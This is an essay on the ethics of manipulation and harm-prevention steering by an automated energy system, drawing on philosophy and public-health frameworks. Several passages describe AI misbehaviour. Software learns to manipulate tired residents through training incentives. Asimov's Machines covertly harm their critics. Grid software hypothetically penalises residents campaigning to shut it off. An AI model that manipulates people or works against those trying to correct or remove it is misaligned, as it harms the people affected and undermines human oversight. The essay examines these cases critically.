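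Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt or temptation have usually tried to conceal the strategy and failed. That is hard to believe in the teenager's case. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that the manipulator hides his intentions, but not necessarily his method. The teenager's intentions aren't hidden either. The theory may still identify the most worrying kind of manipulation by software, since people can at least recognise nagging and get angry about it.

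### Careless influence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk holds that a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method reveals any reason for them to do as he wishes. On this account, manipulation need not be secret. By the tenth hourly message, the operator has plainly stopped giving reasons. The slow button also fits Klenk's account, because the delay does not tell anyone why a warmer room would be a good idea.

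An operator can be careless in this sense even if its methods are rigorous. It might test delays of 20, 40 and 60 seconds on thousands of homes and analyse the results precisely, but it would still be careless if it wanted to know only how many people gave up.

One of Cohen's examples, which he uses against a different theory, suggests that manipulators can care about reasons. A man gives his friend Rachel excellent advice, which is to take a master's degree until the job market improves. He is about to do the same, but he has noticed that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his plans and explains the idea in a flat voice. He deceives her about his plans because he cares a great deal about whether she responds to the reasons for taking the degree. If Cohen is right that this is manipulation, then manipulation does not have to be careless. Conversely, the well-dressed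 job candidate may be careless without being manipulative, since he may not care at all whether his suit gives the panel a reason to hire him.

### A concept without a definition

In *Manipulation*, a later chapter of the same book, Cohen (2025) stops looking for a definition and treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with typical features, none of which every case must have. The ten features he lists include exploiting a psychological vulnerability, getting into the target's head, a lack of transparency, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and influencing people where they don't expect it. The more of these features a case has, the more typical it is of manipulation.

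The timed message has all five features. It relies on a prediction about when a person will be tired, conceals the reason for its timing, and uses her agreement to serve a plan for the whole grid. It also comes from a public service, and few people expect a public service to study how they spend their evenings. The accurate warning serves the same plan but has few of the other features.

The list also explains why deceiving someone need not be manipulative. In another of Cohen's examples, a stranger asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market. The man knows, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He deceives the stranger, but he has no interest in how the stranger thinks and only wants him to go away. The exaggerated warning is different, because the operator chose it to frighten people into doing something.

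Cohen's approach is of limited use in close cases. He thinks we use a kind of perception both to recognise manipulation and to judge which combinations of features qualify. Two inspectors could look at the same thermostat screen and disagree about whether it is manipulative. With the list of features, they would at least know what to look for.

### Where the theories disagree about the five messages

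None of these philosophers discusses the city's messages, but their theories would probably classify them like this.

| | Bypassing or subverting reason | Mistakes (Noggle) | Secrecy (Susser and colleagues) | Carelessness (Klenk) | Cluster (Cohen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate warning | No | No | No | No | No |
| Disclosed default | Partly, since it relies on inertia, though Levy would object | Only if it is a mistake to keep it | No, if people can easily find the notice | No, if the operator cares whether people see the reason | Weak case |
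| Exaggerated warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timed message | Yes, if tiredness impairs judgment | Only if people would refuse when rested | Yes | Yes | Strong case |
| Slow button | Unclear, since people may choose to give up | Only if giving up is a mistake | Yes, if the delay looks accidental | Yes | Fairly strong case |

The theories agree about the accurate warning and the exaggerated one, so an operator that exaggerates can't defend itself by pointing out that philosophers disagree about manipulation.

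Most of the disagreement over the other messages arises because some theories define manipulation by how an influence works and others by the state of mind it produces. Suppose the operator tests the timed message by sending it to one random group at ten in the morning, when 30 per cent accept, and to another when each person is most tired, when 45 per cent accept. If tiredness never makes anyone refuse, two-thirds of the tired people who accepted would have done so anyway. On Noggle's account, the timing led at most the remaining third into a mistake, and fewer if some of them are like the father in the chocolate shop. On Susser and colleagues' account, the operator tried to manipulate everyone in the tired group, including those who refused. The experiment can measure how much the timing affects acceptance, but it cannot show which account is right.

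Sunstein (2025), in *Preventing Theft*, includes "sludge" among the manipulator's tools, and the slow button's 40-second delay is a small amount of sludge. But Susser and colleagues point out that some "dark patterns", their example of design that exploits users, inconvenience people openly. If the screen read "We are making you wait because we would like you to change your mind", the delay would be an open ordeal. It would be just as unfair to someone who urgently needs a cool bedroom, so the operator could not make it acceptable simply by admitting to it.

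Calling a message manipulative does not settle whether to send it. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that some manipulative nudges can be justified. Susser and colleagues think that manipulation always harms a person's autonomy, her ability to make her own decisions, but that a greater benefit can outweigh the harm. Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is inherently bad. Even if the timed message is manipulative, preventing a blackout could be a good enough reason to send it.

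### Can software manipulate without intending to?

The operator could write a rule to send messages when people are tired. But software could also learn to do this without being given a rule, just as it could learn to lengthen the forms of people who are likely to give up. Suppose engineers train it only to raise the share of households that accept the preset. From a nurse's electricity use and past replies, it might learn to message her 20 minutes after she gets home from a shift, without any record of her job or how she feels.

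On a strict reading of Susser and colleagues' definition, nobody has manipulated the nurse, even though she is in the same position as if the engineers had planned what the software did. The definition requires intention, which the software may be incapable of, and the engineers did not know what the software was doing.

Some philosophers think manipulation requires less intent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. The manipulator need not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan is not conscious of this aim.

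An operator that trains software only to raise acceptance, and never checks how the software does so, meets Baron's condition and also seems careless in Klenk's sense. On both accounts, the manipulators are the people who chose acceptance as the target and left the software to raise it. That seems right in the nurse's case, because they could have chosen a different target or checked what the software had learned.

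*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition that applies to the software itself. After examining incentives, intent, harm and covertness as possible factors, it calls a system manipulative if the system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it improves its score in training. The words "as if" allow people to apply the definition without deciding whether the software really has intentions.

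Training clearly gave the city's software an incentive to time its messages. Engineers could test whether it behaves as if it intends to reach people when they are tired by checking what happens when the nurse changes from day shifts to nights. Software that is in effect targeting tired people would soon move its message to the morning, while software with a fixed habit would keep sending it at 7.40 p.m.

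Covertness is harder to test. The software has not tried to conceal anything, and probably has no representation of what the nurse knows. The timing is hidden from her only because she sees one message and not the pattern behind it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that, without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people when their designers did not intend it.

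A definition of manipulation based on behaviour can apply even to plants. Some orchids attract male bees by resembling females, and natural selection has favoured the resemblance for much the same reason that training rewards the timing. Saying that these orchids manipulate bees describes how the flower works without blaming it. We can describe software in the same way and still ask which people are to blame for it.

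The slow button shows why the cause of a system's behavior matters. In three hypothetical cities, opting out takes 40 seconds, and residents see the same spinning circle while they wait. In the first city, a designer added the delay on purpose. In the second, the server is overloaded. In the third, software has learned to send opt-out requests to the slowest server because fewer people then complete them.

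Few people would call the overloaded server's delay manipulation. The server would be just as slow if everyone waited, whereas the learned delay persists only because people give up. That makes the learned delay much more like the designer's delay than like an accident. EU law partly reflects this, since its definition covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those intended to do so.

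The engineers' responsibility can also change over time. On the first evening, they may honestly not know about the learned delay. If one of them finds it in the logs and leaves it in place because the acceptance figures look good, the delay becomes intentional. An engineer who avoids reading the logs for fear of finding the delay is reckless in roughly Baron's sense.

### Can an operator manipulate a population without influencing anyone much?

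For a week in 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw. Sunstein recounts that users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative ones. The average change was tiny, but the experiment caused widespread alarm because it suggested that a platform could deliberately shift the mood of a very large number of people.

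The average effect of a message can be small even when some people are strongly affected. The message comparing each home with its neighbours would save about 48 watts per home in the invented city. All 100,000 homes could save 48 watts, which nobody would notice, or 10,000 homes could save 480 watts each, two-fifths of what they normally use, while the rest ignore the message. The total is the same, but in the second case thousands of people's evenings are noticeably different. An operator that looks only at the total therefore cannot claim that the message hardly affected anyone.

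The number of people an influence affects determines how much is at stake, but not whether the influence is manipulative. If the exaggerated warning raises acceptance from 20 to 21 per cent, only 1,000 more households accept, and nobody can identify them, but the operator has lied to all 100,000. An honest message that saves several megawatts manipulates no one, even though it gives the operator considerable power over the city, in Lazar's sense.

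The theories also define manipulation by what happens to a person's decisions, and 100,000 households do not usually decide anything together. So saying that the operator manipulated "the population" just means that it manipulated many of the people in it.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes between manipulating people's minds and manipulating their situation. He takes an example from Rudinow in which a man named Smith wants a bed in an overcrowded psychiatric clinic. After the admitting officer refuses him, Smith stages a scene on top of a water tower. The police, who believe he is suicidal, bring him back and suggest that the clinic admit him for observation. The officer knows it is a trick but now has to admit Smith. Smith has manipulated the minds of the police and the situation of the officer.

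Manipulating a situation can work without changing anyone's decision. A party that redraws electoral districts in its favour can win more seats even if everyone votes as before.

The city's operator could do something similar with the preset. Suppose the council will make the preset permanent if most households accept it. If the operator asked for volunteers, 20,000 households would sign up. Instead, it makes the preset the default and reports to the council that 90 per cent of households have accepted it. Even if every home had a clear notice and a working button, the operator has largely determined the result by choosing to count silence as agreement. It has hardly influenced any one household, but it has misled the council about what residents want, and residents may end up with a permanent policy that most of them never considered.

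Susser and colleagues fear a collective harm much like this one. They argue that democratic institutions are valuable because they register people's independent decisions, so manipulation that undermines those decisions also undermines the institutions. In the city, the problem could arise even if nobody had manipulated the residents, because the council has mistaken their inattention for a decision.

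Personalised messages can also hide a plan from an entire population, even when each message is true. In an example of Cohen's, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, which Gabby has no objection to. Daphne persuades her to choose B, then C and finally D, with sensible arguments at each step, but Gabby never sees the plan. Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated Gabby, even though she gave her no bad reasons.

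An adaptive system could do across many people what Daphne does over time. It might tell anxious residents about the risk of a blackout, competitive ones how little their neighbours are using, and lonely ones how many people are taking part. Each message could be accurate, and a resident who examined hers would find nothing wrong. She would not know that the software had picked it because of her temperament, or that the people next door had received a different one. She could find out only if residents compared messages, or if the operator published every version and the rule for choosing who gets which.

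## Can preventing harm justify indirect steering?

Even a manipulative message might save somebody's life. Discussions of whether preventing harm can justify manipulation usually start with the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that society may use power over an adult against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant".

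*Public health*, a 2007 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, built an ethical framework for health policy around this passage from Mill. On its reading, harm to others is usually necessary to justify coercion but not always sufficient, because intervening may cost too much. Mill did not apply the principle to children or to others who need looking after. He also accepted reasoning or pleading with an adult for his own good, as long as no one compelled him.

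Indirect steering falls between compelling and persuading. A thermostat preset neither threatens people nor gives them reasons. A message comparing a household with its neighbours applies a little of what Mill called "the moral coercion of public opinion". He counted such coercion as a use of power, so he would probably have accepted the message only if it prevented harm. He would not have objected to an accurate warning about the grid.

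### Protecting people from themselves

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interfering with someone's freedom or autonomy, without their consent, only for their own good. The invented city's preset is therefore not paternalistic if its purpose is to keep the grid running, but it would be if the operator raised the temperature because it thought residents were wasting their money. Schmidt and Engelen point out that many nudges, such as road markings that make drivers slow down, protect people other than those being nudged.

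*For Your Own Good* (Lichtenberg, 2016) reviews Mill's practical reasons for rejecting paternalism. Mill argued that people care more about their own welfare than officials do, and know more about their own feelings and circumstances. He also thought that when the public interferes in private matters, it will probably get them wrong. Lichtenberg thinks Mill overestimated how well people know what is good for them, since overconfidence and self-deception often distort their judgment.

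These reasons are weaker in a power shortage. A resident may well care less about a stranger's ventilator than about her own comfort, and she cannot see how close the grid is to failing. But she still knows things the operator does not, for instance that her flat is under the roof or that her father is ill. So she needs an easy way to undo the preset, even when it is meant to protect others.

Soft paternalists would interfere only to find out whether a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can explain the danger because he does not speak the language. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he understood, and then let him choose. The city could likewise check that a resident with a heart condition knows how hot the preset will make her bedroom, and then respect her decision.

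Many policies protect both the people they steer and others. Seat belts prevent injuries to the people who wear them, and Lichtenberg notes that they also reduce healthcare costs for everyone else. A thermostat preset might lower a household's bills and prevent a blackout. The operator should say which reason it relies on, because the reason determines whom it may steer and for how long. A 12-megawatt shortage is a reason to steer everyone for one evening, while lower bills might be a reason to steer people all summer, but only those who would rather have the money than a cooler room.

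### The argument from coercion to milder means

The best case for steering is a short argument:

1. Preventing serious harm to others can justify coercing people.
2. If a harsh method would be justified, so is a milder one that prevents the same harm.
3. Indirect steering is milder than coercion.

So if the city may impose a cap or a penalty, it may use a preset or a message instead. This argument works well for a default that the operator discloses. If the city could rightly hold every home to 1.08 kilowatts, a resident has little reason to complain that it has changed a setting she can change back, because she keeps every option that the cap would have removed.

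The operator still has to check that the method is milder for the people it affects, because a preset can hurt a frail sleeper more than a small penalty would.

It also has to show that coercion would have been justified that evening. The power to impose a cap does not justify steering people if the shortage was so small that a cap would have been absurd.

### Is a lie milder than a threat?

The argument looks much weaker when the steering is manipulative. In *Why deception is worse than coercion*, Mahon (2024) rejects two assumptions that he thinks philosophers often make without defending. The "Moral Asymmetry Thesis" is that coercing someone is worse than deceiving them, other things being equal. By this he means that the victim ends up equally badly off, as when a thief gets the same wallet by a threat or by a trick. The "Moral Entailment Thesis" is that deception is permissible wherever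 coercion is.

Treating lying as a form of coercion might rescue the argument. The philosopher Sissela Bok wrote that deceit and violence can both coerce people, and Lars Svendsen holds that a liar takes away the other person's power to choose. If a lie were just gentle coercion, permission to coerce would presumably cover it. Mahon answers that threats and lies work differently, and uses Aristotle's account of voluntary action to explain coercion. A person who gives in to a threat resembles sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm, reluctantly but knowing what they are doing and why. A person who acts on a lie lacks that knowledge, and is closer to someone who gives a friend a drink to save him, unaware that it will kill him.

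The political philosopher Martin Wilkinson also thinks manipulation is in one way worse than coercion. People who face a tax or a punishment can still make up their own minds, whereas manipulated people lose control of their beliefs, their actions or both. In the city, a household that receives notice of a $20 penalty knows who is threatening it and with what, and can comply, pay or complain to the council. A household that believes the exaggerated warning doesn't know there is anything to contest until it learns that the warning was exaggerated.

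This reply does not show that every lie is worse than every threat. Threatening to cut off a ventilator is much worse than overstating a shortage by a tenth. Mahon compares threats and lies that do equal harm, but in practice the harms are seldom equal. Still, he seems right that permission to coerce does not include permission to deceive, so an operator that wants to lie needs a separate justification. The argument from coercion still supports honest steering, such as the accurate warning and the disclosed default, because these hide nothing important.

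### The intervention ladder

Policymakers often rank their options from the gentlest to the most forceful. The best-known ranking in public health is the "intervention ladder" of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Each higher rung requires a stronger justification.

| Rung, from the bottom | Example from health | Equivalent in the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | Watch the situation | Watch the meters |
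| Provide information | Encourage people to walk more | Send the accurate warning |
| Enable choice | Offer help to stop smoking | Lend people batteries |
| Change the default | Serve a healthier side dish instead of chips | Turn on the preset |
| Offer incentives | Tax breaks on bicycles | Pay volunteers to save more |
| Use disincentives | Tax cigarettes | Charge a penalty |
| Restrict choice | Take unhealthy ingredients out of food | Cap each home |
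| Eliminate choice | Isolate infectious patients | Cut homes off |

A British government drew on the ladder in a public health strategy for England, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Council cited in white paper on public health*.

Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, argues that the rungs are in no clear order. A cycle lane is on a higher rung than a leaflet, but it restricts nobody and gives people a new way to travel. It is also unclear why taxing tobacco should interfere with a smoker more than paying him to quit. Dawson mainly objects that the ladder ranks policies only by how much freedom they leave, although the council also cares about health and fairness. Limiting the hours when shops sell alcohol is on a higher rung than raising its price, yet it might work better and be fairer to poor drinkers.

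Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, object that the ladder treats every intervention as reducing autonomy. They propose a two-sided ladder, on which an intervention can also increase autonomy. For instance, a text message telling a patient when her power will go off lets her plan her evening.

The council can fairly reply that it offered the ladder as a way of comparing policies, not as a formula, and that it also thought doing nothing might need a justification. But ranking policies by freedom causes a particular problem for steering, because it leaves out honesty. The exaggerated warning forbids nothing, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. If it counts as information at all, it belongs near the bottom of the ladder, five rungs below an openly announced cap, so an operator that worked its way up from there would lie to people before it limited their electricity.

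Dawson also finds two rules behind the idea of choosing the "least restrictive alternative". Ross Upshur's rule is to try gentler methods first and use more coercive ones only if those fail. This could be disastrous on a single hot evening, because the operator might not learn that its messages had failed until the grid failed too. Lawrence Gostin's rule is to choose the least intrusive of the methods that would best achieve the goal. Dawson finds this rule rather trivial, because nobody would want more restriction than the goal requires. It is less trivial for an operator, which may well choose an unnoticed lie over a cap because the cap would draw complaints.

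### Six conditions

The council's framework has more to offer than the ladder. It asks whether a policy's aim is important enough, whether the policy will achieve it and whether a less intrusive one would do. It also discusses evidence, risk and unequal effects. Together with the harm principle, these points suggest six conditions for steering people to prevent harm:

1. The operator names the harm, including who would suffer it, how badly, and how likely it is if nobody steers anyone.
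2. It has good evidence for this and admits how uncertain the evidence is.
3. The steering would work well enough to prevent the harm.
4. No less objectionable method would prevent it.
5. The harm prevented is serious enough to outweigh what the steering costs people.
6. The burden is shared fairly and does not fall mainly on those least able to bear it.

The fourth condition uses the word "objectionable", whereas the council's wording concerns how far a policy intrudes on people's lives. "Objectionable" is broader, so a lie can count against a method even if the method intrudes very little.

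An explanation that suits the operator is not sufficient evidence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics uses a parliamentary committee's phrase, "policy-based evidence", for research that governments commission or interpret to support existing plans. It also thinks that an expert's honest answer will often be "we don't know", or an estimate with wide limits.

The sixth condition is easy to overlook because a policy can treat everyone alike and still affect them unequally. Anti-smoking campaigns reached the whole British population, but better-off people quit faster. An early evaluation of Sure Start, a British programme for families in deprived areas, found few benefits overall and some signs of harm to the most deprived families. A city could easily make the same mistake with a preset that is a minor nuisance in a well-insulated house but dangerous in a flat under a tin roof.

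### Closing the last megawatt

With the preset as the default, the invented city saves 11 of the 12 megawatts it needs to save. Suppose that unless it saves the last megawatt, the grid will fail in an uncontrolled blackout that kills 1 in 500 of the 2,000 people who depend on medical equipment, or four expected deaths. If the evidence from earlier blackouts is consistent with a death rate anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, the operator should give the range of one to ten expected deaths.

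Whether a method is effective depends on the size of the whole power shortfall. Saving another 0.9 megawatts would still leave the city short, so a message likely to save 0.3 megawatts is not enough unless the operator combines it with another measure.

Suppose the exaggerated warning, which falsely claims that the whole city will go dark unless the household accepts the preset, would save the full megawatt. An openly announced cap of just under 1.1 kilowatts per home would save it too. The cap would take about 100 watts from each of the 10,000 homes that opted out of the preset, except those with medical equipment, and almost nothing from anyone else.

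The lie therefore fails the fourth condition. Its only advantage over the cap is that the operator avoids complaints. The cap is more coercive, but people can see it and object to it. Taking 100 watts from fewer than 10,000 homes for an evening is a small burden to impose to prevent four deaths. The cap is also reasonably fair, since those homes are using more than the others, though some will have opted out because somebody there is frail. The operator would have to give those households a quick way to lift the cap.

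Operators also do not need to hide the default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew it had been chosen because defaults usually work. Results from medical decisions may not apply to thermostats, but an operator that wants to keep a default secret should at least test whether secrecy makes any difference.

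The preset's own risks count under the fifth condition. If half of the nine serious illnesses expected in the invented city's enrolled homes were fatal, the preset would be expected to cause 4.5 deaths, slightly more than the blackout would. The operator would then have to find out who was falling ill and exempt them before using the preset again.

### When only a lie would work in time

Now suppose the software controlling the cap has crashed. Switching off individual districts would take half an hour, but the grid will fail in ten minutes. The operator has good evidence that an accurate warning would save only half a megawatt, because many people would realise that their own 100 watts cannot make much difference. The operator could save the whole megawatt by falsely telling each household that its answer will decide whether the grid fails.

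On a strictly Kantian view, the operator must not send it. Kant thought all lying was wrong, and Mahon notes that he even argued it should be a crime to lie to a would-be murderer to protect the victim. Most people would find it hard to tell the families of the four dead that honesty mattered more. Wilkinson holds that a minor manipulation can be justified if it does enough good. His example is painting lines on a road that make drivers think they are going faster than they are. Mahon's argument does not rule this out either. He denies that a lie is permissible just because coercion would be, but saving four lives could itself be a reason to lie.

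If the facts are as described, sending the false message is probably justified. It would still wrong the people who received it, and the operator should tell them the truth as soon as the danger has passed.

The facts are seldom so clear, though. The benefit of the lie is how much more harm it prevents than the best honest alternative. If an accurate warning had a 70 per cent chance of closing the gap and the false one had an 80 per cent chance, the lie would prevent 0.4 more expected deaths than the accurate warning, not four. If the operator had the authority to charge a penalty for heavy use, it could also announce one as quickly as it could send a lie.

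Lying might also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. If there are ten such evenings in a summer, and lost trust makes an uncontrolled blackout ten percentage points more likely on each, the city should expect one extra blackout, which would cancel out the four lives saved.

The emergency is a better excuse for an engineer at a control desk than for an automated system. An engineer with ten minutes left may have no other choice. But software sends a false message because somebody decided months earlier that it should, or allowed it to, and that person had time to arrange an alternative. They could have built a backup for the cap, or asked the 20,000 volunteers to let the operator briefly switch off their air conditioners in an emergency. If the volunteers agreed, cutting 50 watts from each would save the megawatt without deceiving anyone.

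### What counts as harm?

If steering people is justified when it prevents harm, its limits depend on what counts as harm. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close their bars and liquor stores, after a campaign about crime, children and house prices rather than the immorality of drinking. In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Bernard Harcourt (1999) uses the votes to show how the harm principle had lost its force. He argues that it would have ruled out such restrictions thirty years earlier, but by the 1990s their supporters had learned to argue in terms of harm. New York's mayor, Rudolph Giuliani, for example, justified a crackdown on graffiti and begging by claiming that disorder led to murder.

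Their opponents, who had once called smoking marijuana a victimless crime, now argued from harm too, pointing to the damage done by the war on drugs. Once both sides can show some harm, they have to argue about how much there is and which is worse, and Harcourt thinks the harm principle doesn't help with that. The philosopher Joel Feinberg had refined the principle by leaving out trivial harms and taking probability into account, but he accepted that legislators would have to use their own judgment to compare serious ones.

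An operator could stretch the word "harm" just as easily. Blackouts kill people, and heavy demand makes them more likely by wearing out transformers. Heavy demand also raises prices for poor households and pollutes the air. These claims may all be true, and together they would justify steering every household every day.

The definition of harm used so far would not rule this out, because pollution does damage people's health. The other five conditions are more restrictive. A preset that saves a little wear on a transformer in mild weather is probably disproportionate, and planting trees or buying a bigger transformer may well be less objectionable. Fixing the trigger in advance would also help, for example by allowing the preset only on days when supply is forecast to fall short of demand.

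Another question is who is doing the harm. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, argue that writers who refer to "the harm principle" have shifted between at least two different principles. It matters, for instance, whether we may restrict only harmful conduct, or any conduct if restricting it would prevent harm. A resident who runs her air conditioner seems harmless, since 100 watts is one ten-thousandth of the missing megawatt, but the four deaths will happen if 10,000 people reason as she does.

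Her share may be larger than it looks. Suppose nobody knows, to within a megawatt, how much power the city needs to save. Each 100 watts then has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the grid to fail. Since a failure would kill four people, using those 100 watts causes 0.0004 expected deaths, or one death for every 2,500 people who do it. That is a lot to risk for a slightly cooler room, so the operator has a good reason to ask her to accept the preset. It can give her this reason honestly, whereas it would be dishonest to tell her that everything depends on her.

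### When every allocation harms someone

Preventing a blackout helps nearly everyone, but many allocation systems allocate a limited number of places. If one patient gets a protected place on the blackout list, another goes without. An operator that steers someone away from applying can always claim to have prevented harm to the person who got the place instead, but it has reduced harm overall only if that person needed the place more.

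Suppose the city has 500 protected places for its 2,000 patients. Without protection, 500 of the patients each have a 1 in 200 risk of dying during an uncontrolled blackout, and the other 1,500 each have a 1 in 1,000 risk. The average risk is still 1 in 500. The operator could fill the places strictly by risk, reserve 70 per cent of them for the high-risk group, or hold a lottery.

| Rule | High-risk patients protected | Other patients protected | Expected deaths |
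|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly by risk | 500 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 70 per cent reserved for high risk, 30 per cent for others | 350 | 150 | 2.1 |
| Lottery | About 125 | About 375 | 3.0 |

Ranking by risk saves the most lives, but all the expected deaths are then among people who had no chance of a place. So preventing harm cannot fully justify any of the three rules, and the city also has to explain to the 1,500 why their risk should count for less.

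*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines how such rules affect different groups. Under what Moon and Guha call hierarchical prioritisation, an agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, until resources run out. Under weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the resources.

They apply both rules to October 2024 figures on people in shelters in a large North American city. Suppose the city gives families permanent housing before single adults. Refugees are more likely than other people to be in families, so they do better, even though the policy does not mention refugees. When there is housing for only 5 per cent of people, 5.5 per cent of refugees get it, compared with 4.4 per cent of everyone else. An official might consider a gap of about one percentage point acceptable. A single man who is not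 a refugee might notice that refugees have a 26 per cent better chance than non-refugees. Giving families 70 per cent of the housing and single adults 30 per cent reduces that advantage to 13 per cent.

The relative gap between groups can change quickly when there is little to share. If 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another receive something, the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the first group is only about 20 times as likely to get it, although the difference is still 39 points. Moon and Guha conclude that an agency looking only at the difference may miss how unequal the system feels to the people in it.

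The study's model is deliberately simple. It assumes that agencies treat everyone within a category alike, its 70 and 30 per cent shares are arbitrary, and it does not measure how much each person benefits from a home. Helping those in most need may require accepting a large relative gap. In the invented city, moving from a strict ranking to weighted shares gives the lower-risk patients a chance but adds 0.6 expected deaths. Because of this study, the sixth condition should also require an operator to check how a rule affects groups it does not name, and to report both the difference and the ratio.

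### When predictions are wrong

An operator that steers people to prevent harm often has to predict who will cause it. Suppose the city announces a limit but does not build it into the meters, and 1,000 of the 100,000 households will exceed it. Software predicts which ones. It flags 80 per cent of the households that will exceed the limit (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of those that will not (its specificity).

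| | Will exceed the limit | Will stay within it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged households, or about 14 per cent, were going to exceed the limit. The software is fairly accurate, but households that will comply outnumber those that won't by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces thousands of mistakes. The software would need a specificity of about 99.2 per cent to be right about half the households it flags.

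People often overlook how common something is to begin with. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics gives the example of a screening programme that cuts breast cancer deaths by 25 per cent. If four women in 1,000 would otherwise die of the disease, the programme saves one in 1,000, although "25 per cent" sounds like 25 in every 100. An operator could mislead a council in the same way by reporting that its software "catches 80 per cent of overusers" without saying that about six in seven of the households it flags have done nothing wrong.

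How much this matters depends on what the operator does to flagged households. If it sends them an accurate message asking them to stay within the limit, 4,950 of them waste a few seconds reading it. If it sends them the exaggerated warning, it lies to 4,950 households that were never going to cause the harm. If it cuts them off, it punishes those 4,950 for something they were not going to do.

The plan might even depend on those households. Suppose the 1,000 overusers would each exceed the limit by 1 kilowatt, which adds up to the missing megawatt. Even if all 800 the software found complied, the city would still be 200 kilowatts short. The 4,950 others could make up the difference by saving about 40 watts each. The steering would then prevent the blackout, but partly by getting people who were already within the limit to use less than their share.

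In this case metering is a better method than prediction, because the meters show within minutes which homes are over the limit. The operator can send a warning to only those homes. A person could then check the ones that do not respond before anyone interferes with their supply, since some will be running a hot tub and others may have an unregistered oxygen concentrator.

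## Who should judge whether the steering is justified?

It matters who applies the six conditions for steering people, because an operator could satisfy all of them on paper using its own assessments. The operator estimates how many people a blackout would kill, decides which methods are less objectionable, and counts those who fall ill. The candidates for judge are the system itself, its operator or developer, experts, the people it steers, and an elected body.

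### Software that judges its own case

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines run the world's economy, and war and hunger have disappeared. Then small errors appear. A steel company produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls behind schedule, and mercury mines in Spain produce too little. The Society for Humanity, a movement of influential people, opposes the Machines. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects its members of ignoring the Machines' instructions.

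The robot psychologist Susan Calvin instead concludes that the errors must be deliberate, because the Machines would detect disobedience and allow for it in their next instructions. The errors cause opponents of the Machines to lose their jobs or some of their influence, and do little other damage.

Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Calvin believes that the Machines apply this law to humanity as a whole. Their reasoning would then be:

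1. The Machines must prevent harm to humanity.
2. Humanity would suffer greatly if it lost the Machines.
3. The Society might get rid of them, so it threatens humanity.
4. Costing a few of its members their jobs is a small harm that prevents a great one.

The second step counts a threat to the Machines' rule as a harm to everyone. That claim may be true, but only the Machines assess it, and the third step counts anyone who disputes it as a danger. The original First Law would have protected each opponent as an individual, but the version about humanity lets the Machines sacrifice some people's interests for the rest.

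The best defence of the Machines is that they want nothing for themselves, know far more than any government and do very little harm compared with a war. Calvin adds that people never controlled their future anyway, because economic forces and wars determined it. The Machines would do rather well if judged on the six conditions alone.

But the Machines, unlike a recession, single out their critics, who are the people most likely to discover a mistake. Byerley has no way to check whether the Machines are right, and when he asks them about the errors, they decline to explain.

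Software could reason like this without any First Law. Suppose the invented city's software minimises expected deaths, and 200 residents campaign to switch it off. It predicts that switching it off would lead to one more blackout this summer, killing four people, and gives the campaign a 25 per cent chance of success. By its estimate, the campaign adds one expected death. Moving the organisers up the disconnection list, so that they spend their evenings coping with power cuts instead of holding meetings, might add only 0.01, so the software would move them. Its figures could all be accurate, but they leave out whether residents are entitled to run their grid another way, even a slightly worse one.

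Engineers could program the software not to count its own removal as a harm. They would also have to check for other rules with the same effect, since giving "uncooperative households" lower priority might affect the same 200 people.

### Why good ends are not enough

Lazar sets three standards for the use of power, which he calls "what", "how" and "who". Power must serve justified ends ("what"), follow a proper procedure ("how") and be held by people with the authority to use it ("who"). The six conditions mostly concern the "what" standard.

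Lazar gives three reasons why power also needs proper procedure and authority. Power can interfere with individual freedom. It places some people above others, even if those above behave well. And it can prevent a community from governing itself, if the people who shape its shared life do not act on its behalf. These objections apply even when power does good. Lazar thinks enough good might override them, but only proper procedure and authority can fully answer them.

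A proper procedure, in his account, treats like cases alike and lets people understand the reasons for a decision and challenge it. Those in power face review and possible dismissal if they persistently misuse their power. Software that nobody can explain makes such a procedure difficult. *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on rationing in medicine, calls the use of opaque algorithms problematic but does not rule it out where they are highly accurate.

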